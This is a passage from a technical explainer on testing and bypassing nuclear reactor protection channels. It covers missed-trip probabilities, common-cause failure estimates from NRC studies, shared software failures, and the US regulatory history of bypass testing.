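An indefinite bypass weakens the protection more than a short test does. A plant that left one channel bypassed all year would have a missed-trip probability of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 1,500 times the two-out-of-four figure instead of 25 times. It would also have one failed channel and one under test whenever it tested any of the other three. Under the NRC's standard specifications for the AP1000, operators can trip a failed channel instead of bypassing it, and the plant can keep running either way if they do so within a set time.

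### Tests that leave the vote in place

A computer can test parts of a channel while the channel's vote still counts. *Power supply with nuclear reactor* calls for continuous testing of the computer because the target probability of failing to trip was no more than 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, but the processor's circuit cards were expected to last less than 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A timer sends the computer alternating ones and zeros, and an alarm sounds unless the computer returns the same signal within about 20 milliseconds. If the computer freezes and stops resetting a second timer, that timer opens the channel's trip breakers, which counts as a vote to trip.

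Another test in the patent checks the last part of the trip circuit. Ten times a second, the circuit cuts the current to the breaker's undervoltage coil for 5 milliseconds, which is too short for the breaker to open. A detector checks that these interruptions get through. A bypass blocks them along with any real trip signal, and when they stop reaching the detector, the other three channels receive a signal that this one is bypassed. This bypass signal therefore depends on whether a trip could get through, not just on the position of a switch.

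Jhee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Transition Modeling of Automatic Periodic Surveillance Test Logic*, propose a way to test the bistable without a bypass. They note that earlier automatic testers still relied on operators to start each test and generally needed the channel in bypass. In their design, the test runs inside the chip that does the voting channel's comparison. At set intervals, the chip takes the current measurement and adds slightly more than the distance to the setpoint:

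Test input = current value + margin to the setpoint × exceedance factor

If reactor power is at 80 percent, the setpoint is at 90 percent and the factor is 1.2, the test input is 92 percent, and a working bistable should produce a trip signal. The chip labels the test input and the resulting output. Labeled outputs go only to the test logic, never to the logic that counts votes. The test logic compares them with the expected answer and sends a pass or fail result to a maintenance panel.

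If this works, the 25-fold penalty for testing in bypass disappears. The chip could also test itself far more often than technicians can, which would shorten T and so reduce p. But Jhee and colleagues have only simulated the design, with a simple stand-in for the real protection logic. The simulation showed that the test goes through all its steps in the right order. It did not show that a labeled signal can never reach the vote, or that a real trip signal still gets through during a test, and operators would need evidence of both before they stopped using the bypass. Jhee and colleagues leave the separation between testing and protection for later work on hardware. The test also begins after the transmitter, so it would not detect a transmitter frozen at a normal reading.

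### How often to test

More frequent tests find faults sooner, but they also put channels in bypass or trip for more hours. For the four-channel plant that tests in bypass, finding faults sooner matters more. If it tested every three months instead of every month, it would spend only 0.55 percent of the time in bypass, but p would triple to 1.5 × 10⁻³, and the average probability of a missed trip would rise from 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁸. On these formulas, testing less often never makes a missed trip less likely. The reasons to test less often are to reduce spurious trips, the cost of the work and wear on the equipment.

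Cho and Jiang looked for the best balance in the CANDU, a Canadian reactor with two separate shutdown systems. They studied the first system's trip on high neutron power, which uses two-out-of-three voting. Each of the 26 states in their model specifies how many channels have hidden faults, whether one is under test, and whether the reactor is running normally, has tripped or faces an upset that the channels cannot stop. The plant moves between states at fixed rates of failure, testing and repair. Each test covers one channel and lasts an hour, during which one false vote from either of the other two trips the reactor.

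They varied the number of tests from 1 to 312 a year. As expected, more tests meant less unavailability and more spurious trips. To compare the two, they converted both into a probability of core damage:

- A spurious trip damages the core if the plant then loses its normal power supply (probability 4.5 × 10⁻³) and cannot cope with the loss (1.1 × 10⁻⁴). Together, that is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷. Most of the first figure comes from a count of ten grid failures in 2,617 reactor trips.
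- A missed trip damages the core if the backup trip in the same shutdown system fails (4.5 × 10⁻⁴) and the second shutdown system fails too (1 × 10⁻³). Together, that is 4.5 × 10⁻⁷.

The total was lowest at 61 tests a year, about one every six days, or around 20 per channel. The plant would need about 72 tests a year to keep the unavailability of the channel logic below its allotted 5 × 10⁻⁵. In this model, a plant that meets its reliability target tests somewhat more often than is best for safety.

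The result depends heavily on the two conversion figures, which make a missed trip slightly less harmful than a spurious one. That is plausible only because the channels have two backups, and because Cho and Jiang multiplied the backups' failure probabilities as if the backups failed independently. If one cause could disable both, a missed trip would count for much more and the best number of tests would rise. It would also rise if the plant had a fourth channel and tested in bypass, since that would remove most of the spurious trips in the model. Longer tests would lower the best number.

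Their figure for spurious trips also allows a rough comparison of bypassing and tripping the tested channel. Suppose a plant had no backups and every missed trip damaged the core. If each spurious trip has a 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ chance of damaging the core, two million spurious trips would do as much harm as one missed trip. Testing a four-channel plant in the tripped state adds four million spurious trips for each missed trip it prevents, so it would cause about twice as much core damage as it avoided. This assumes that the CANDU figure holds for other reactors and that the channels fail independently.

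## Shared causes of failure in the operating records

In the late 1960s, US regulators assumed that a plant would have an ATWS less than once in a million years because its protection systems had so many redundant parts, and they did not require designers to plan for one. They relied on redundancy much as the formulas for independent channels do. In 1969, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised the concern that one cause could disable several redundant parts together, making missed trips more likely than regulators thought. The NRC study of Combustion Engineering plants describes the estimates that followed.

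In 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, estimated that a protection system would fail in about 7 of every 100,000 demands (6.9 × 10⁻⁵). It based this on two failures, at the N Reactor in the US and at Kahl in Germany, in 1,627 years of reactor operation, about 1,000 of them in naval reactors. In 1976, the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, counted no failures in 110,000 trips and estimated 7 × 10⁻⁷. In 1978, the NRC estimated 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ from the Kahl failure alone in about 700 reactor-years, but recommended a value of 3 × 10⁻⁵ to allow for expected improvements. At a plant that needs one automatic trip a year, even the recommended value would mean an ATWS at least 30 times as often as regulators had assumed.

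The highest of these estimates is about 160 times the lowest, mainly because the analysts counted different reactors and different failures. There were at most two failures on record, so including or leaving out one changed the result greatly. In later studies for the NRC, engineers at the Idaho laboratory instead used failures of individual components, which are much more common.

### Measuring how often failures are shared

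In a common-cause failure, two or more similar components fail at or near the same time from one shared cause. The Idaho engineers excluded failures caused by other equipment failing. For example, if four bistables stop working because their shared power supply fails, the analyst should model the power supply rather than count a common-cause failure of the bistables.

The Idaho studies use alpha factors instead of a beta factor, to allow for causes that disable only some of the channels. Suppose technicians test one bistable at a time and, whenever they find a failed one, check the other three for the same fault. In 1,000 such cases, they might find that the bistable failed alone 952 times, with one other 37 times, with two others 9 times and with all three others twice. The alpha factors would then be about 0.952, 0.037, 0.009 and 0.002. The NRC's *Fault Trees*, part of the appendices to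 the Combustion Engineering study, gives these values for bistables.

Let Q be the probability that a given bistable fails for any reason, which is the 5 × 10⁻⁴ used earlier for p. The probability that it fails in an event involving exactly k bistables is αₖ × Q. Adding this up over all four bistables counts each event k times, so:

Probability that exactly k of four fail together = (4 / k) × αₖ × Q

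| Bistables that fail together | Alpha factor | Probability when a trip is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | 0.0366 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Exactly three | 0.0094 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All four | 0.0019 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

Two-out-of-four voting fails when three or four bistables fail, and the alpha-factor estimate for that is the 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ mentioned earlier. A beta factor of 4.8 percent would cover the same share of failures but treat each one as a failure of all four bistables. The result would be 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, more than three times as high, because most shared failures in the alpha-factor estimate affect only two bistables, which the system can survive.

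### From event reports to a system estimate

The engineers used the reports on significant events that plant operators have to send the NRC. These rarely cover the failure of a single redundant part, so the engineers also used an industry database to which plants voluntarily reported component failures. For the Combustion Engineering study, people with experience operating nuclear plants read about 2,400 records and sorted them by whether the fault could have prevented a trip and whether the component had failed completely.

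The number of demands on each component is an estimate based on the number installed, the test schedule and the history of reactor trips. Most of the evidence on channels comes from tests, because records of real trips often don't show which channels had received a signal to vote.

To combine the component estimates, the engineers drew a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure of the whole system and works back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. They counted the system as failed if at least 7 of 36 shutdown rods did not drop. They assumed that one channel was in bypass 1.6 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. They modeled an upset in which the steam generators lose their water supply, and assumed that two variables could trip the reactor, high pressurizer pressure and thermal margin. Thermal margin is calculated from several measurements and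 shows how close the fuel is to overheating.

The engineers applied the same method to Westinghouse plants, and the NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* summarizes the results. The Westinghouse figures below are for plants with analog channels, and the Combustion Engineering figures cover four versions of the design.

| | Westinghouse, 1984–1995 | Combustion Engineering, 1984–1998 |
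|---|---|---|
| Records reviewed | About 15,000 | About 2,400 |
| Mean unavailability, automatic trip only | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 90 percent range | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Share from common causes | About 95 percent | About 99 percent |
| Mean unavailability if operators can also trip the reactor | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

Both results are within or slightly below the NRC's 1978 range of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and well above what independent failures alone would produce. In the Combustion Engineering plants, independent failures account for roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ of the total. Halving the chance that each component fails independently would therefore barely change the result.

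In the Westinghouse plants, 46 percent of the unavailability comes from two circuit cards, called undervoltage driver cards. The votes from all the channels pass to two parallel trains of logic, and each train has one of these cards, which triggers its trip breaker. If both cards fail, the automatic trip fails, however many channels have voted to trip. The bistables contribute 11.5 percent, and the cards that process the sensor signals contribute 7.8 percent. Plants that had replaced their analog channel electronics with a digital system had almost the same unavailability, 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, because most of the risk lay in parts that the replacement did not change.

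### Bypassing a channel when failures are shared

With independent channels, bypassing one of four made a missed trip 1,500 times as likely. The alpha factors give a very different result.

Suppose channel A is bypassed. The trip then needs two votes from B, C and D, so a shared cause that disables any two of them blocks it. Any event that disables three or four of the original channels disables at least two of these, as do three of the six possible double failures (BC, BD and CD). The bypass therefore adds 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, half the probability of a double failure, to the original 7.2 × 10⁻⁶. Independent failures add a little more, for a total of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.

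| State of the channels for one variable | Missed trip, independent failures only | Missed trip, with shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| Four channels, no test | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One bypassed | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One tripped | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Average with 1.6 percent of the time in bypass | 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The bypass now makes a missed trip 3.6 times as likely while it lasts, and testing in bypass raises the average by about 4 percent instead of 25-fold. The factor of 3.6 hardly depends on how reliable a bistable is, because Q appears in both probabilities. It depends mainly on how many of the shared failures affect two bistables and how many affect three or four. (The diagrams in the NRC appendix show 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ for shared failures with one channel bypassed, but this appears to be a misprint, since the alpha factors and the tables both give 2.6 ×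 10⁻⁵.)

The bypass causes a smaller relative increase in the average probability of a missed trip because the starting probability is much higher. The absolute increase is larger, though, at about 3 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ in the independent model.

Shared causes affect the choice between bypassing the tested channel and leaving it tripped. If the channels fail independently, a plant that needs this trip once a year gets about four million extra spurious trips for each missed trip it prevents by testing with the channel tripped. With shared causes, the number falls to about 130,000. That is well below the two million that the earlier comparison treated as equal to one missed trip, so by that measure a plant that relied on one variable should test with the channel tripped rather than bypassed.

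### A second variable helps, but not as much as it seems

Most upsets affect more than one variable. If pressurizer pressure and thermal margin both reach their setpoints, either can trip the reactor, so the trip is missed only if both sets of channels fail. If the two sets of bistables failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ squared, or about 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

The NRC study gives 7.7 × 10⁻⁷, about 15,000 times as much. The two variables use the same kind of bistable, so the study treats all eight bistables as one group that a shared cause could disable. Adding the second variable then makes a missed trip only about nine times less likely. The second variable would help more if it used a different kind of bistable, because one fault would be less likely to affect both sets.

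With channel A bypassed for both variables, the probability rises from 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, a factor of 2.2, but the time-weighted average rises by only 2 percent. Because the second variable makes missed trips rarer, it changes the choice between bypassing and tripping the tested channel. With the same alpha factors, leaving A tripped for both variables would reduce the probability during a test to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. But each variable could now produce its own spurious trips, so testing in the tripped state would add about 4.4 million spurious trips for each missed trip it prevented. Bypassing is again the better choice, by about a factor of two. That margin is small enough to depend on the illustrative assumption of one false vote per channel per year, but further variables would widen it.

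Bypass testing has an even smaller effect on the whole protection system. With two variables, it adds about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to a total of 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, an increase of 0.2 percent. Leaving one channel bypassed all year would add only about 13 percent.

### Why the relays matter more than the channels

The table below gives the breakdown for the Combustion Engineering design with eight trip breakers, which Calvert Cliffs uses. In the last column, the operators also try to trip the reactor by hand and fail one time in 100.

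| Part of the system | Automatic trip only | Share | With manual trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 10.4% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Logic matrices | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.6% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Control relays and trip breakers | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 77.9% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Control rods | 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 11.2% | 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Whole system | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

Across the four versions of the design, the channels account for 10 to 12 percent of the unavailability. The engineers considered even this an overestimate, because almost every upset that requires a trip should affect at least three variables. When they modeled three variables, the channels' share fell to between 4 and 5 percent.

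The four control relays, K1 to K4, contribute 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, or nearly two-thirds of the total. Each relay has a failure probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about a quarter that of a bistable. But if K1 and K2 both stick, one of the two power paths stays live and the rods stay up, even if K3 and K4 work. Two relay failures can therefore block a trip, whereas the trip still works with any two of the four channels failed. A second variable can't compensate for failed relays either, because every automatic trip signal passes through the same four.

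More breakers do not always make a trip more reliable. Some later plants have four trip breakers instead of eight, and the study estimated that shared mechanical faults in the breakers were about 30 percent less likely to block a trip in these plants. The eight-breaker arrangement has more combinations of failures that leave power on the rods.

The manual trip cuts the system's unavailability by about 75 percent because it avoids the control relays and acts on the breakers directly. In the oldest Combustion Engineering design, used at Palisades and Fort Calhoun, the manual trip works through the same final relays as the automatic one, so it reduces unavailability by only 13 percent. An additional way to trip the reactor therefore helps most when it avoids the parts most likely to fail together.

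### What the shared failures were

The engineers identified 65 actual or potential common-cause events in Combustion Engineering plants. None completely disabled a group of redundant components. In one, someone finished a test without reconnecting the shunt trip coils on half of the trip breakers, though the undervoltage coils could still have opened those breakers. In another, the digital calculators in three of the four channels developed memory errors within three days because of faulty circuit boards, one of which had been in place for only two days.

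Coils in some bistable relays also shorted on four occasions over five years, apparently because they had deteriorated with use. The shorts affected three bistables the first time, eleven the second and two each of the other times.

Across all the reactor designs the laboratory studied, about 80 percent of common-cause events came from ordinary wear or components drifting out of specification. These events usually left the components degraded but still able to work. Errors in design or manufacturing caused 7 percent, and human errors in operation, maintenance or procedures caused 6 percent.

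The less common causes may be more dangerous. According to the NRC study, design changes and faulty procedures have the greatest potential to disable every component in a group. It cites a modification to all four containment pressure transmitters that prevented them from causing a trip, and a calibration procedure that contained a wrong value. Neither happened at a Combustion Engineering plant, but both could happen at a plant of any design. Wear tends to reach different components at different times, so tests can find it in one before the others fail. A wrong calibration value can affect all four channels once technicians have calibrated them, and a test that uses the same wrong value will not reveal the error.

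### How much the estimates depend on judgment

The records contain too few shared failures to support these estimates alone. The engineers judged that the 65 Combustion Engineering events were too few for a stable starting estimate, so they added events from two other makers of pressurized water reactors, for a total of 366. They then adjusted the pooled alpha factors using the records for each component. Without the pooled data, the estimated probabilities of shared failure fell far below 10⁻¹⁰. This drop reflects the small number of events and is not evidence that the plants were that reliable, but it shows how much the final figure depends on the pooled data.

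The study attributes most of the system's unavailability to shared failures of the control relays, yet it found no such failure in the Combustion Engineering records. It found one or two failures of single relays in about 16,000 tests and multiplied the resulting probability by alpha factors drawn mostly from other components. The records do not show that the relays share causes of failure as often as those components do, although this may well be true. The bistable estimate is better supported, with 27 events, but its 90 percent range for the failure of three out of four still spans a factor of 200.

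Partial failures required judgment too. If two bistables had both drifted and an engineer gave each a 50 percent chance of failing when needed, the event counted as a quarter of a double failure and half of a single one. The engineers also had to apply events from groups of 2 to 130 components to a group of four. If an event had disabled both components in a pair, they had to estimate whether it would also have disabled a third and a fourth. They set the probability at 85 percent for each added component, based on patterns in the data.

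These choices could shift the system estimate up or down. They are less likely to bring back the 1,500-fold increase from bypassing a channel, because even rare shared failures contribute more than independent ones. If shared failures of bistables were 100 times rarer than the study estimated, the four-channel figure would be 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, still more than 100 times the figure for independent failures. A bypass would then make a missed trip about 14 times as likely.

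### What newer records add

The component failures in the Combustion Engineering study come mostly from 1984 to 1995, and shared failures became rarer during those years. The laboratory has since updated its alpha factors for plant equipment in general. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses data through 2020. The laboratory planned its next update for 2026, using data from 2011 to 2025.

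Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that common-cause events of all kinds in US plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. Events in which every component in the group failed dropped from five a year to one every two years. With fewer events, the alpha factors are harder to estimate, and Ma and colleagues suggest that analysts may need a new method.

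When they analyzed types of equipment separately, the starting alpha factors for pumps and generators were 40 to 70 percent lower than the pooled values, while those for strainers, which filter debris from water, were two to three times higher. Failures caused by environmental conditions, such as heat or debris, were also much more likely than average to affect several components. So if an engineer finds one transmitter damaged by heat, the average alpha factor probably understates the chance that the others are damaged too.

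### Shared software

Newer protection systems often have four separate divisions, each with its own computer. If all four run the same program, a mistake in its logic can affect every division when a particular upset occurs, since all four receive nearly the same measurements. For such a mistake, the alpha factor for losing all four divisions would be close to 1, and adding a fifth division with the same program would not help.

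Engineers do not yet have good data on how often this happens. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, searched 1,580 reports that US plants sent to the NRC from 2016 through 2023. They found 43 events involving digital control equipment, 20 of them related to software. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor trips, about 5.6 percent of the total. These events involved many kinds of plant system, including turbine controls and radiation monitors, so they don't give a failure rate for protection systems.

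A larger industry database contained 636 possible digital failures from 1997 through 2023, including 178 related to software. The records lacked a cause for 61 percent of the software failures. They also did not consistently include the number of devices in use, how long they had run or how often the plant had needed them, so the researchers could not calculate reliable failure probabilities. An earlier review by Brookhaven National Laboratory, which Liu and colleagues cite, found 97 digital events in 618 reports from 2005 to 2015 and classified 18 of them as confirmed or potential common-cause failures.

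Liu and colleagues recommend modeling two kinds of shared digital failure separately. In the first, redundant computers or programs that do the same job fail together, for example when four divisions have the same faulty trip logic. In the second, one digital failure disrupts several different systems, such as a network fault that stops a pump and removes information from the operators' screens. Alpha factors describe failures among similar redundant parts, so they don't suit the second kind. Analysts usually have to trace those failures through the plant's connections.

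Testing could supply some of the missing evidence. To show with 95 percent confidence that a shared software error was no more likely to block a trip than the shared bistable failures in the Combustion Engineering study, at 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ per demand, a designer would have to run the software through about 400,000 simulated upsets without a failure. The simulations would also have to resemble the upsets that real plants experience, including any that the designers had not foreseen.

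## How US regulators came to allow testing in bypass

US rules allow operators to take a channel out of service while the reactor runs, but the general rules set no time limit and don't specify whether operators should bypass the channel or leave it tripped. The NRC settled these points separately for each vendor's plants, mostly in the 1980s, relying largely on risk estimates that the plants' owners supplied.

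### What the rules require

Criterion 21 of the NRC's general design criteria requires that technicians be able to test the protection system while the reactor is running. The criterion also lets a plant fall below its minimum redundancy during a test if the designers can show in some other way that the system is reliable enough. This exception allowed arguments based on probability, for example that a test is too short to reduce reliability much.

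Criterion 22, on independence, requires that the effects of natural events, accidents, maintenance and testing on redundant channels not disable the protection, unless the designers can justify the result on "some other defined basis". Miller applies this criterion to the bypass equipment at Comanche Peak because, without access controls, technicians could bypass more than one group of channels at once. Criterion 23, on safe failure, also applies to bypass equipment, and at Comanche Peak a loss of power ends any bypass in progress.

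Criterion 24 requires the protection system to be separate from the normal plant controls. Some plants use one channel for both. If that channel fails, or technicians remove it from service, the remaining channels must still meet all the requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, writes more detailed standards that the NRC adopts into its regulations. IEEE 279, published in 1971, repeats the single-failure criterion in clause 4.2. Clause 4.11 requires that technicians be able to test one channel at power without tripping the reactor, and that the remaining channels meet the single-failure criterion by themselves. One-out-of-two systems can't meet the criterion with a channel bypassed, so the clause exempts them if the plant can show acceptable reliability, for instance because the bypass is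 brief. Clause 4.13 requires a continuous indication in the control room whenever someone has deliberately bypassed a protective function, and clause 4.14 requires the plant to control who can do so. Clause 6.7 of the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, the successor standard, has a requirement and exemption similar to those in clause 4.11.

With one channel bypassed, a variable with four channels still meets the single-failure criterion, but a variable with three does not.

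### Which edition applies in 2026

IEEE has withdrawn IEEE 279 in favor of IEEE 603, as the NRC (1999) noted when it was updating its own rule, but many older plants may still use it. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) lists the editions that apply:

| Plant | Standard for the protection system |
|---|---|
| Construction permit before January 1, 1971 | The plant's own licensing basis, or IEEE 603-1991 |
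| Construction permit after that date but before May 13, 1999 | IEEE 279 (1968 or 1971 edition), or IEEE 603-1991 |
| Application on or after May 13, 1999 | IEEE 603-1991 |

In the same document, from December 2025, the NRC proposed adding the 2018 edition of IEEE 603. Existing plants could choose it when they modify their systems, and new applicants would have to use it. Its new clause 5.16 requires designers to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function. The NRC would make only the first sentence of the clause binding and treat the rest as guidance. Even so, the rule would fill part of the gap still noted in the introduction to the general design criteria. The comment period ended in February 2026, and the NRC does not appear to have issued a final rule since, so the 1991 edition is probably still the newest in force.

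In September 2026 the NRC also proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules that would cover existing plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). In October it completed its first major reactor rule under the same executive order, a rule on using test data from government reactor projects (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). The overhaul therefore seems to have been unfinished in late October.

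### The Westinghouse owners' proposal

In February 1983 the Westinghouse Owners Group, an association of companies that run Westinghouse plants, sent the NRC a report known as WCAP-10271. The owners were concerned about how much the required testing and maintenance interfered with plant operation. They modified the proposal after trip breakers failed at the Salem plant that same month. In its final form it contained four changes, which the NRC summarized in *Issue 112*:

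| | Existing rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time between tests of an analog channel | One month | Three months |
| Time a failed channel may stay untripped | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Time allowed in bypass while technicians test another channel for the same variable | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| State of a channel during a routine test | Tripped | Bypassed |

The NRC accepted the report for reactor trip systems in February 1985, with limitations. *Issue 112* gives these estimates of the combined effect:

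| Effect of all four changes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Probability of a missed trip, per demand | Up 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Core melts caused by ATWS, per reactor per year | Up 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Core melts following spurious trips, per reactor per year | Down 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All core melts, per reactor per year | Down 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The NRC took these figures from WCAP-10271, so they are the applicants' own estimates. Brookhaven National Laboratory helped the NRC review the report.

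WCAP-10271 estimated that testing the analog channels took 3,120 hours per reactor per year. Testing every three months would save about two-thirds of that, or roughly one person's working year, which the NRC valued at $100,000. For 61 Westinghouse reactors with an average life of 26 years, the saving came to about $160 million. All of the estimated saving came from testing less often, and none from testing in bypass. The estimate also left out the electricity that plants would no longer lose to spurious trips.

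The NRC concluded that the risk would stay essentially the same and that the saving was significant. It did not rely on the small calculated improvement in safety.

### What the four figures leave open

The estimates cannot show whether testing in bypass was a good idea, because they combine it with three other changes that shift the results in the same direction. Testing less often makes missed trips more likely and spurious trips less likely, as do leaving a failed channel untripped for longer and replacing a tripped channel with a bypassed one.

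The figures from the previous section allow a rough comparison for a variable with four channels, assuming the failure rates and shared causes estimated for Combustion Engineering bistables. Going from monthly to quarterly tests triples the probability that a bistable has a hidden fault and adds about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to the probability of a missed trip. Testing in bypass instead of in the tripped state then adds about 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 3 percent of the total increase. The share would be larger for a variable with three channels, and many Westinghouse variables have only three.

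It is also unclear whether the four changes together made the plants safer. The net gain of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is the difference between two uncertain estimates. It disappears if the increase in ATWS core melts was 40 percent larger than estimated, or if the benefit from fewer spurious trips was 29 percent smaller.

A reasonable change in one assumption can turn the estimated reduction in risk into an increase. The first two figures in *Issue 112* imply that, at a plant needing one automatic trip a year, about one missed trip in eight would melt the core. *Justification for Increasing the Reactor Trip System On-Line Test Intervals* (Enzinna, Levinson and Swanson, 1989) used the equivalent of one in five for plants built by another American vendor, Babcock and Wilcox. With that value, the extra core melts from ATWS would be 8 × 10⁻⁸ a year, and the four changes would increase the total risk by 1 × 10⁻⁸.

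Either way, the change is tiny. If the owners' estimate was right, all 61 reactors together would have one fewer core melt in about 800,000 years. The added probability of a missed trip is less than 2 percent of the 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ that the Idaho engineers later estimated for Westinghouse systems. These figures are fairly good evidence that the changes made little difference to safety, provided the estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ is roughly right.

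The estimated increase of 4 × 10⁻⁷ is open to some doubt. Engineers at the Idaho laboratory, who reviewed the owners' analyses for the NRC, reported that longer test intervals raised unavailability three- to fivefold in the Westinghouse analysis. An increase of 4 × 10⁻⁷ fits this only if the starting value was between 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷, but the same review used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for Westinghouse plants. The two results may describe different sets of changes, since the NRC approved longer test intervals only for the analog channels. The Idaho engineers also thought the analysis overstated the increase because it gave no credit for faults found early or for trips on a second variable.

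The limit to analog channels mattered because it left the trip logic and breakers on their existing test schedules. The logic and breakers contributed far more than the channels to the later Idaho estimate for Westinghouse plants.

### Estimating the reliability of very reliable systems

After the Salem failures, the NRC required every plant to show that its test intervals were consistent with a highly reliable trip system. The owners had to consider uncertain failure rates, common-cause failures, operator errors, wear from testing and the reduced redundancy during tests. All four owners' groups submitted analyses and found that their systems were very reliable.

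The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, issued in June 1989 for the Callaway plant in Missouri, accepted the conclusion but not the precision of the numbers. It described such estimates as very uncertain because the systems rarely fail, there is little experience to support the estimates, and the probabilities of common-cause failure are hard to determine. The staff considered the estimates useful for evaluating test intervals but wrote that they "must be used with caution".

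The Idaho review attached to the evaluation compares the owners' figures with estimates that the NRC had based on worldwide experience:

| Plants | Estimate in the owners' analyses, per demand | NRC estimate, per demand |
|---|---|---|
| Babcock and Wilcox, Davis-Besse design | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Babcock and Wilcox, Oconee design | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Combustion Engineering | 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
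| General Electric | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Westinghouse | 5 × 10⁻⁵ (from a separate NRC report) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

For Davis-Besse, the two estimates differ by a factor of 300,000. The Idaho engineers attribute such differences to uncertain data, the small number of real failures, simplifications, and models that vary in detail. The Westinghouse figures agree, but this is weak evidence about WCAP-10271 because the estimate in the first column did not come from it.

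The NRC also doubted that more frequent testing would help much. Testing more than once a week was generally impractical, and even weekly tests would reduce the probability of failure by less than a factor of four compared with monthly ones. More tests could also stress the equipment and make common-cause failures more likely, and some faults would escape any test. These arguments addressed whether monthly tests were frequent enough, so they offer less support for reducing testing to once every three months.

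### Locks, lights and keys

The NRC approved WCAP-10271 on the condition that technicians not use temporary jumpers or lifted leads to bypass a channel for routine tests. A jumper is a loose wire that carries current around part of a circuit, and lifting a lead means disconnecting a wire from its terminal. A technician can easily forget to undo either one, and there may be no sign of it in the control room. For example, someone at a Combustion Engineering plant left shunt trip coils disconnected.

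Plants therefore needed permanent bypass equipment. At Comanche Peak, Westinghouse put it in the same cabinets as the channels, so that technicians could see which channels were in bypass without relying on a display elsewhere. The neutron detectors have a bypass panel with a key switch, and each detector channel has its own locking toggle switch. For the other instruments, the lock is on the cabinet door. Westinghouse operated the key switch, a toggle switch and a relay 300 times each, which represents one bypass every three months for 60 years, plus a 25 percent margin.

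NRC guidance calls for an automatic signal in the control room for any bypass that a plant expects to use more than once a year. Comanche Peak has four warning windows, each covering one protection set, a group containing one channel for each of many variables. The windows show an operator that a channel in set II is bypassed, for example, but not which variable it measures. If two windows are lit at the same time, channels in two sets are bypassed, but they may measure different variables.

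Miller argues that no credible single failure of this equipment could disable the protection system, but part of his argument is weak. The worst failure he considers is a channel that stays in bypass while the indications show that it has returned to service, so technicians might bypass a second one. He relies on the cabinet's status light to reveal this, even though the failure he describes gives the technician a false indication.

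Such a failure would matter most for variables with three channels. The Comanche Peak equipment covers several of these, including coolant flow and high water level in the pressurizer. With two of the three channels bypassed, the reactor could not trip automatically on that variable. Even with only one bypassed, Miller's statement that enough channels would remain to trip the reactor is true only if both remaining channels work. He does not show that those two would meet the single-failure criterion by themselves, as clause 4.11 requires. Bypassing these channels therefore has to be justified by the short duration of the test and by the other variables that could trip the reactor.

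Vendors differ in how they prevent a second bypass. Comanche Peak controls who holds the keys. Combustion Engineering plants have only one key for each trip function, according to the NRC manual. Babcock and Wilcox plants have an interlock that blocks a second bypass regardless of which keys the technicians have.

### The dispute over "a four-channel system with bypass"

The owners of Babcock and Wilcox plants wanted to test their channels every six months instead of every month. In December 1988 the NRC agreed, on the condition that operators trip a failed channel after no more than 48 hours in bypass. Several of these plants already had permission to leave one of their four channels bypassed indefinitely, and the owners asked to keep that permission.

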